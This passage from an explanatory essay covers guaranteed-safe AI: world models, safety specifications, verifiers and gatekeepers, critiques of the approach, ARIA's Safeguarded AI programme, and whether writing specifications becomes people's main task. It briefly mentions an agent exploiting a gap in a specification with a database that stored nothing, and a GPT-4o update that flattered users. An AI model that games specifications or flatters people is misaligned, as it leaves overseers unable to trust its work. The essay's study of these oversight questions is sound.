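Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. Each approach has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

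A hypothetical AI system controls the cooling in a vaccine store and tries to save electricity. One evening, when power is expensive, it proposes to leave the cooling off for three hours.

1. The specification requires the vaccines to stay between 2 and 8 °C.
2. In the world model, the store is at 5 °C and warms by 0.4 to 0.9 °C an hour without cooling, depending on the weather and on how often the staff open the door.
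3. The verifier takes the worst case. After three hours the store could reach 5 + 3 × 0.9 = 7.7 °C, so it approves the plan. For a four-hour plan the worst case is 8.6 °C, and it would refuse.

The four-hour plan would usually have done no harm. If the store warmed by 0.6 °C an hour, it would reach only 7.4 °C. The model is designed to allow for more warming than is likely, which raises the owner's electricity bill.

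The verifier examines only the proposed plan, so the AI system that produced it can be a neural network nobody understands. On this point, Dalrymple and colleagues require less than the 2023 proposal did. They also require a specification that the system can satisfy completely. Once the vaccines are certain to stay between 2 and 8 °C, the system gains nothing by doing more, whereas it could always do more toward a goal like "make the store as safe as possible".

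### What the guarantee depends on

The full guarantee is that the vaccines will stay below 8 °C if the store really is at 5 °C, warms by no more than 0.9 °C an hour, and starts cooling again when told to. Any of these assumptions may be false, because the thermometer may hang in a cold corner, somebody may leave the door open, or the compressor may fail to restart. The specification could also be wrong, since light can spoil some vaccines even at 5 °C. Verified software fails in similar ways, but this guarantee depends much more on assumptions about the physical world.

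Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest checking the world model while the system runs, with a trusted backup ready to take over. If an open door warms the store by 3 °C an hour, the temperature will rise by 0.5 °C in ten minutes, but the model allows a rise of at most 0.15 °C. The backup can then turn the cooling on at 5.5 °C, long before any vaccine spoils. This works because the warming is slow and a thermometer can detect it, but it would do little against a harm that nobody can see or undo.

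They also give a formula for including doubt about the model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the chance of an error in the store's model is one in 10,000 per hour. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then about 99.8% for a day, but only about 42% for a year. The true probability may be much higher, because not every error in the model spoils a vaccine.

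To guarantee a 99.9% chance of a year without an error, the chance of an error in any given hour would have to be below about one in nine million. The proof can't supply that number. Someone who relied only on observation would need about 3,000 error-free years in one store, or three in each of 1,000 similar stores, to be 95% confident that the error rate was that low. That confidence would apply to the coming year only if conditions stayed similar to those already observed.

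### Four rules, from easiest to hardest

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, while people usually care about outcomes. That difference largely determines which safety rules anyone can write today.

| Rule | What a formal version must describe | Can people write it today? | Harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets into this computer without valid credentials | The software and its inputs | Yes | Someone uses a stolen password |
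| This machine never makes a DNA sequence on a forbidden list | The order, the list and the machine's controls | Yes, once people agree on the list and on what counts as a match | A dangerous sequence is not on the list |
| This chip stops working after a set date or outside a permitted area | The chip, its clock and sensors, and the ways of tampering with them | Partly | The chip does harm before the date and inside the area |
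| This system causes no serious harm | Everything the system can affect, including people | No | None, if the definition of harm is right |

Tegmark and Omohundro call the rule about credentials "quite easy" to write. Proving that a real computer follows it takes far more work, and the proof covers only some attacks. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that depend on methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers' products, which a proof about the code doesn't prevent.

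The logic of the hardware is simple, but the possible physical attacks are complicated. An attacker might feed a chip a false location or open its case. Tegmark and Omohundro want devices that use sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and other conditions to detect tampering, and that erase their secret keys when they detect it. Ideally, they also want a proof that the devices detect every physically possible attack. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable a device. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

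Specifying that an AI system "causes no serious harm" requires definitions of both harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for each, but concede that neither is easy to formalize in general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against giving advice it believes is harmful would avoid some of this difficulty, but would require a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

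### A forbidden list and a harmless molecule

The most heated dispute has been about DNA. To enforce a list of banned sequences, a machine compares the letters of each order with those of each entry. The rule can also cover near matches, but whether an order matches still depends only on its letters, not on what happens to the DNA after it leaves the machine.

To prove a molecule harmless, you would have to show what it does inside cells, in people of different ages and health, in other species, and in any use a customer might find for it. A sequence that matches nothing on the list may be one that nobody has studied. A match doesn't prove bad intent either, since a laboratory working on a vaccine may have a good reason to order a listed sequence.

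Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticizes the 2023 proposal on this point. He says verifying DNA as safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. People don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Defenders answer that the target is narrower, and Dalrymple and colleagues list "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early tasks. But in the same paper they also imagine an AI system that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify whether the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence stays below a set bound. The 2023 paper required designs "provably safe for humans". The critics are right about these broader claims, though a machine could enforce a list of prohibited sequences without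 modeling disease, as the defenders argue.

A more cautious rule would allow only sequences on an approved list. It would block unknown dangers as well as known ones, but it would also block most new research. Someone would still have to judge whether each approved sequence was safe, because the proof would show only that the machine kept to the list.

### Objections from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

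*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the approach's defenders, describes Andrew Dickson's critique and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson's main objection, much like Fetzer's in 1988, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are physical. Engineers formally verified properties of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, perfect software would remove only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state of a body or a brain in enough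 detail. He expects rough estimates over short periods rather than guarantees.

Martinez Suñe, who now works on Safeguarded AI at ARIA, replies that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. Engineers already work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This didn't require simulating every atom of a bridge. But bridge engineers could learn from many collapses, and it would be unacceptable to let engineered pandemics happen in order to measure their frequency. A probability bound is a weaker guarantee than a proof of perfect safety, but it still needs a model that is accurate about rare cases.

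Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and says he likes formal verification. He objects that a world model and a verifier don't solve the safety problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argue that any way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing those beliefs down in a world model at least lets regulators and outsiders challenge them. In the vaccine store, an inspector could dispute the figure of 0.9 °C an hour, which would be much harder if it were implicit in a neural network. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and a precise probability can make people more confident than the evidence warrants.

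They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, people should be able to build accurate enough world models. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan, including those nobody has thought of, while an attacker needs only one that works and can find it with a rough model and some trial and error.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks are far too large to verify. Even a small one has billions of parameters, and a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real network. This counts against proofs about the network itself, but much less against checking each plan, as in the vaccine store. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code written to replace networks would match them at what machine learning does best, while Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance.

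### Narrow rules and broad ones

A narrow rule lets people know exactly what they are checking, but it doesn't prevent harms it doesn't cover. A broad rule covers more harms, but the proof that a system follows it depends on a model of far more of the world, and nobody can test that model on the rare events that matter most.

One way to reduce the problem is to choose a conservative rule, which ensures safety but also forbids some safe actions. Such a rule doesn't have to capture everything people value, which nobody knows how to write down. The temperature limits for the vaccine store leave out nearly all human values and still protect the vaccines. This approach works well when a system can do its job while staying far from danger. In the store, caution uses an extra hour of electricity, but a rule against ever cutting anyone would make a surgical robot useless.

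People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This is easy enough when the people are staff opening a door. But a patient who gets medical advice from a chatbot might misread it and take ten times the dose. Hardly any useful advice can be proved safe if the model includes that mistake, and leaving it out means someone has to justify assuming that no patient will make it.

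This matters most for AI systems that could manipulate people. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could model human psychology with enough margin for error, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. The critic suspected that the proposal meant either not building such systems or restricting them to tasks that people can formally verify, and asked what share of useful work those tasks cover.

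Sometimes a rule for a whole system is easier to write than rules for its parts. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so nobody can fully specify the component of a self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians. But "the car doesn't hit anyone" can be written in terms of positions and speeds. Proving that a car meets this rule still requires a model of how often its cameras miss someone. For cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a detailed set of rules for the situations the model covers and a smaller core of safety rules for everything else. A backup system would enforce the core.

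### How Safeguarded AI changed direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, first directed by David Dalrymple, was meant to test these ideas in practice. When it began in 2024, one goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Another was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, which checks the system's outputs as the verifier does in the vaccine store. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses. The program's planned applications included energy networks and clinical trials.

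In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to spend £18 million on a dedicated machine-learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. The money went to tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

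ARIA then canceled the next round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now wants the program to make society more resilient to AI.

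Both reasons differ from the one the critics gave. ARIA didn't conclude that world models were impossible, but it also hasn't shown that they work for the threats Dickson had in mind. The change shows that the guarantee also depends on people using the gatekeeper, because even a perfect verifier for one company's AI system can't protect against another system that anyone can run without it.

Some work on physical systems continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun testing uses with industrial partners. The team needs these models before it can guarantee anything about the deliveries themselves.

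ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. It says their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. This work is close to the kind of verification Hatfield-Dodds supports, though he warns that verified software is no substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. Such verification also has a better record. In an earlier American program called HACMS, formally verified components on real vehicles, including a helicopter built to carry a crew, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

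ARIA acknowledges in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of expected attacks may omit a real one, and that the trusted base may contain false assumptions. Projects therefore run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The projects can run until November 2027, so most of the evidence is still to come.

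Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids and medical devices, using specifications that limit how much an AI system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She expects that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The program is paying for tools to help people examine both, for example by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

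## Does specification become the main human task?

If trust comes to depend on specifications, as Ammann expects, then writing and examining them could become most of what people do. Several people who work on software think it will. Kleppmann expects programmers to stop reading AI-written code, as they have stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. The challenge would then be to define the specification, which he considers progress because writing a specification takes much less work than writing a proof.

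In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, predicts that specification will become "the core engineering discipline". He thinks good engineers already know what they want to build, but proving it correct takes too much work. As a shortcut, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For example, a sorting program that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one is too slow to use as a product, but any programmer can see what it does. An AI system can write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same output. However, the slow program's output also includes details that nobody asked for. When sorting customer orders by city, it returns two orders from Lyon in a particular sequence, and a fast program that returned them the other way round would fail the proof.

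Sean Grove, who works on alignment at OpenAI, told engineers in his talk *The New Code* (2025) that code is only 10 to 20% of the value a programmer brings. This is his own estimate, and he gives no data for it. He says the rest is talking to users, setting goals, planning and checking whether the result helped anyone. He compares keeping the code a model generates and throwing away the prompt to shredding the source and saving the binary. He expects the scarce skill to be writing specifications that capture intent and values, which product managers and lawmakers already do.

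De Moura and Grove mean different things by a specification. De Moura means a formal statement that a program can be proved to satisfy. Grove's example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which is English prose with difficult test prompts for each clause. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, the Model Spec already had a section against flattery, so people could tell the behavior was a bug and not a policy. The section was useful even though nobody could have proved anything from it. It is much easier to believe that people will spend their time saying what they want in some form than that most of them will write formulas.

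Miranda suspects that knowing what a human wants may be inseparable from being human, so the job of specification might stay with people. He admits, though, that machines might learn to ask the right questions.

### What Brooks wrote in 1986

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his 1986 paper *No Silver Bullet* that deciding precisely what to build was already the hardest part of building software. He called this difficulty essential, and the difficulty of expressing the result in a programming language accidental. He reasoned that removing all the accidental difficulty couldn't make programmers ten times as productive unless it took more than nine tenths of their effort. He didn't expect proofs to change this, because he thought much of the essential work was debugging the specification.

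Some recent figures support him. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 484 Microsoft developers spent 11% of their working week on coding. If AI did all of that and nothing else changed, they would get about 12% more done. The share depends heavily on what counts as coding. In another survey it cites, developers spent over 60% of their time on coding, counting debugging and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Removing 60% of their work would make them two and a half times as productive, which is still well short of a tenfold gain.

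Specification can become the main human task without taking any more time than it does now. Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to build and 32 hours on everything else. If AI cuts the 32 hours to 4, deciding what to build still takes 8 hours, but it is now two thirds of the engineer's work.

Specification may be no harder than it was in 1986, but its mistakes are more likely to reach the user, because easier proof removes some of the ways people used to catch them. A programmer who writes the refund code by hand has to decide what it does on day 31, so she asks the owner. De Moura calls this kind of friction beneficial and wants the work of writing specifications to replace it. When nobody writes or reads the code, nobody uses common sense to fill a gap in the specification, and a strong solver may exploit the gap, as the agent did with the database that stored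 nothing.

Galois, the company where Mike Dodds works, sees a different bottleneck. Its essay *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that proofs from different tools don't fit together. The field has dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C, for example, so a proof about a program may not connect with a proof about the compiler. The essay calls for one shared definition of each major language. Choosing that definition is also a kind of specification, but a few specialists could do it once for everyone, so it would hardly become most engineers' main task.

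### How engineers' time has shifted

There is less evidence on how engineers now spend their time than confident predictions suggest. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, and 95 people answered both. Most participants (82%) reported spending less time writing code.

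In *The Middle Loop*, a talk about the research, Vella (2026) explains that the time saved did not go into design, although many people had assumed it would. Engineers reported spending less time on almost all of the six tasks in the survey, including design. Vella and Blincoe suggest that the time went into directing the AI system, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. They call this *supervisory engineering work*.

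The six tasks were designing, writing, refactoring, reviewing, testing and debugging. They didn't include gathering requirements or writing specifications, so the survey can't show whether engineers now do more of either, though directing an AI system often includes telling it what you want. People are also poor judges of their own time. In a randomized trial that Vella and Blincoe cite, developers took 19% longer with AI tools but estimated that the tools had saved them 20%. The first survey predates the release of Claude Code in February 2025, after which coding agents became mainstream.

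Other sources differ on the direction of the change. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from Google's research program on software delivery, reports that developers often spend the time they save on checking what the AI wrote, and that 30% have little or no trust in AI-generated code. But a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, as described in Scientific American, found that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time generating code and less on project management, such as reviewing other people's contributions. This is the opposite of what you would expect if specification were becoming the main task.

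The surveys of engineers give better evidence of a shift toward supervising and checking than of a shift toward specifying. Nobody seems to have measured anything comparable for mathematicians, so there are only predictions. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), about AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, suggests that recognizing a useful idea, repairing gaps and presenting the argument clearly may matter more as proof search gets easier. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) assumes that human attention and shared understanding will become the scarce resources.

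### Finding out by seeing results

Brooks thought clients couldn't completely specify a modern software product before they had tried some versions of it, and he recommended building prototypes and growing software gradually. *The Specification Spectrum* raises a similar concern about proofs. To prove that a whole AI-generated system is correct, someone must first write a complete and flawless specification, a requirement the paper calls "specification inversion".

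Cheap proofs partly solve this problem because they let people afford to change their minds. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, and on a project of that size a new requirement could mean months of extra work. At the median price in the VeriContest run, $1.20 a proof, the shop owner could revise a small rule and prove it again fifty times for about $60.

De Moura adds that people learn from failed proofs. Say the owner requires that a refund never exceed what the customer paid the shop. The proof fails because the program also reimburses return postage, which the customer paid to the post office. The owner now has to decide whether she meant to forbid that, and she may never have thought about it.

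This works when a program does something the specification forbids. But if the owner forgot a rule, no proof will fail, and she will find out when customers complain, which takes as long as it did in 1986. She also has to read each new version, which hasn't become any faster.

Mathematicians are now revising a goal of their own in this way. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, tries to state what they want from solving problems. He needs five attempts, because each of the first four allows something they don't want:

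| Attempt | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Solve as many unsolved problems as possible | Wrong proofs, such as the many supposed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis that mathematicians have long received by email |
| Also verify the solutions | Correct proofs that nobody understands |
| Also communicate them so that mathematicians can understand them | Readable proofs that no one takes up in their own work |
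| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | Published results that never reach the textbooks |
| Also build them into the definitive theory of the field | Tao doesn't say, but he puts a question mark after "final attempt" |

Tao says mathematicians rarely had to spell this out, because progress on one of their goals usually helped with the others. Solving a hard problem tended to produce new techniques, trained students and, eventually, better textbooks. So the number of problems solved was a good enough proxy, much as x was in the two-good example while the system could move only a little. He expects AI to increase that number so much that it no longer tracks progress on the other goals.

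### Proofs that nobody has digested

Tao's later attempts suggest that asking the right question is only part of what mathematicians do. De Toffoli and Duede, two philosophers, argue in *After Math* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gave an answer but perhaps not a solution. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which lets people understand why the result is true and use the ideas elsewhere. Mathematicians used to get both together because nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede want both, since an inspiring argument with gaps can also slow a field down when nobody knows whether to rely on it.

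A dispute over sphere packing shows how much the difference can matter. In 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, and the mathematician Maryna Viazovska began formalizing her proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined the project, and the team welcomed contributions from AI companies. One company, Math Inc., then stopped communicating, finished the formal proof in secret with its AI agent Gauss, and told the team in early 2026.

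Math Inc.'s formal proof of Viazovska's theorem was complete, and nobody objected to the formal statement. Yet *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because no one had doubted the theorem. The volunteers had wanted to understand it better and to build a library that others could reuse, but AI-generated proofs tend to be long and narrowly aimed at the task. The company had optimized for proving the theorem in Lean, which was only a proxy for what the volunteers wanted. It has since promised to help revise the code.

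Perhaps mathematicians should add understanding to the specification, roughly as Tao proposes. He would not publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a verified proof that no human can explain as incomplete. By that rule, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was incomplete when Alpöge announced it, because he admitted he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

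I find this persuasive as a rule for journals, but it doesn't make understanding a form of specification. A machine can prove a theorem without anyone's help, but a requirement that a mathematician understand the proof can be met only if a mathematician spends the time. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* raises the question of whether mathematicians as a group can know something that none of them has read. Collas (2026) takes the strongest position in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that human understanding is the product of mathematical work and that theorems and proofs are its residue.

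AI systems may make the understanding easier to acquire. Within days of the announcement, there was a version of the Riemann proof short enough for a mathematician outside Anthropic to check. Tao expects AI explanations to improve too, but he warns that they can be too smooth. A human author's awkward remark or unusually careful lemma shows readers which step was hard, and a polished text can hide the difficulty. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh warns that mathematicians risk losing direct experience of understanding.

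The objection is weaker for software. Most people who use a compression library want their files back and don't care how it works. But understanding an answer can also reveal a fault in the question. The one-paragraph proof of Erdős problem 124 relied on the zeroth powers, which the harder version of the problem excludes. Readers could see this by following the proof, but not just from knowing that Lean had accepted it.

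Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, objects to searching for something meaningful that AI leaves to people. He wants mathematicians to keep asking questions and building theories, and to use AI for more than proving theorems, such as finding patterns in data. He says they first need a clearer consensus on what they want mathematics to be. Such a consensus would be a specification in Grove's sense, but hardly in de Moura's.

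### Drafting, checking and authorizing

AI systems that write specifications are another reason to doubt that specification will be the main human task. They already do this well for short problems. But drafting, checking and authorizing a specification are different jobs, and people may be needed for them for different reasons.

Models will probably soon be able to draft specifications without human help. The software engineer Benjamin Congdon recalls a senior colleague predicting in late 2022 that engineers would end up writing mostly tests and specifications. Three years later, tests had become one of the first things Congdon felt comfortable delegating. Public code contains many tests, and they follow predictable patterns. Formal specifications are rarer, so models have had fewer examples to learn from, but the recent scores suggest that this obstacle is temporary.

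Checking is harder to hand over, because it depends partly on what only the owner knows. If she hasn't said whether a parcel can be returned on day 31, a system can only predict her answer. She may also need help to check a formal specification. Congdon points out that reviewers need to know the language well enough to find holes, and quotes the consultant Hillel Wayne's guess that every expert in TLA+, one of the more popular specification languages, would fit in a large school bus. De Moura expects AI systems to explain specifications in plain language. That should help people who can't read formulas at all, but in Siu and colleagues' experiment, English versions made no significant difference to how well people judged specifications.

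Miranda suspects that only a human can know what humans want. As a claim about ability, this seems fairly weak to me. People contradict themselves even about simple bets, and an assistant who has worked with someone for years may predict that person's decisions better than a stranger could, even though both are human. An AI system might learn to do the same.

Even if a system could predict the owner's answer every time, it wouldn't have the authority to commit the shop to a new refund policy, just as her accountant may know exactly what she will sign without being entitled to sign it. She owns the business, pays for its mistakes and can be sued. None of this depends on her being the better judge, so a more capable system doesn't weaken her claim to decide.

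But she can delegate that authority. She might let the system settle any question worth less than $50, in which case she has authorized the limit instead of each rule. If people delegate a lot, they could be left with a small number of important decisions rather than a working life spent writing specifications.

Engineers seem to have kept authority over decisions so far. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analyzed what four prominent early users of coding agents had written about their work in 2025. The agents could draft specifications and suggest alternatives, but the engineers made the decisions. In a 2026 survey of a broader group, agents took part in much more of the work, but people remained accountable. Ververs and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and don't generalize from it. *Professional Software Developers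 Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, similarly found that developers plan before implementing and validate everything the agents produce.

However, people can have formal authority over specifications without really exercising it. De Moura quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that he always clicks "Accept All" and no longer reads the changes, though he was more careful with code he cared about. Pesce expects people to work mainly on ratifying specifications, choosing what they require, supplying their premises and updating them as the world changes. Someone who ratifies fifty specifications in an afternoon is responsible for all of them but has probably understood very few.

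### A benefit rule and two paydays

When one person owns a shop, it is fairly clear who should authorize its refund policy. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a voting system or a medical device, whose specifications contain value judgments that affect many people. Grove compares specifications to the US Constitution, which legislators can amend and courts interpret case by case. A British welfare benefit shows how this can work when software carries out a public rule.

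Universal Credit supports people who are out of work or on low pay. Software calculates it each month from the wages that employers report to the tax authority. In simplified form, a working parent could keep the first £300 of a month's wages without losing any benefit, and lost 63p for each pound above that. Some parents had a payday close to the end of their assessment month. When it fell on a weekend, their employer paid them early, so the software counted two wages in one month and none in the next. For someone earning £1,000 a month, the effect was this:

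| | First month's wages | Second month's wages | Benefit lost over both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual paydays | £1,000 | £1,000 | £441 + £441 = £882 |
| Early payday | £2,000 | £0 | £1,071 + £0 = £1,071 |

She lost £189 because she could use the £300 allowance only once. Her pay and her needs had not changed.

Danielle Johnson and three other working single mothers took the government to court. In January 2019 the High Court ruled that the department running the benefit had misread the regulation. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal decided that the department had read it correctly, but that it was irrational for the minister not to have fixed the problem. The government changed the regulation that November. The two courts disagreed about whether the same calculation followed the rule. A proof that the software matched the department's reading would have been valid throughout, but it would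 not have settled whether that reading was correct or whether the minister should have fixed the problem.

A computer could have found the case before anyone lost money by searching for a counterexample to the requirement that two people with the same circumstances and the same pay over a year get the same benefit. But the search would also have found people whose pay really rises and falls from month to month, and the government had deliberately chosen a monthly calculation. Someone had to decide which differences in benefit were unfair. Programmers had no right to make that decision, and neither would an AI system, however well it understood the regulation. A vote among claimants might not have produced a consistent answer, for the same reason that the shop's three owners couldn't agree on a refund policy.

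The people affected also had little say in the rule until they sued. De Moura argues that making a specification formal and public brings disputes about values into the open, though it doesn't resolve them. With a public, executable version of this rule, a welfare adviser could have entered an early payday and seen that £189 was missing, years before the case reached a judge.
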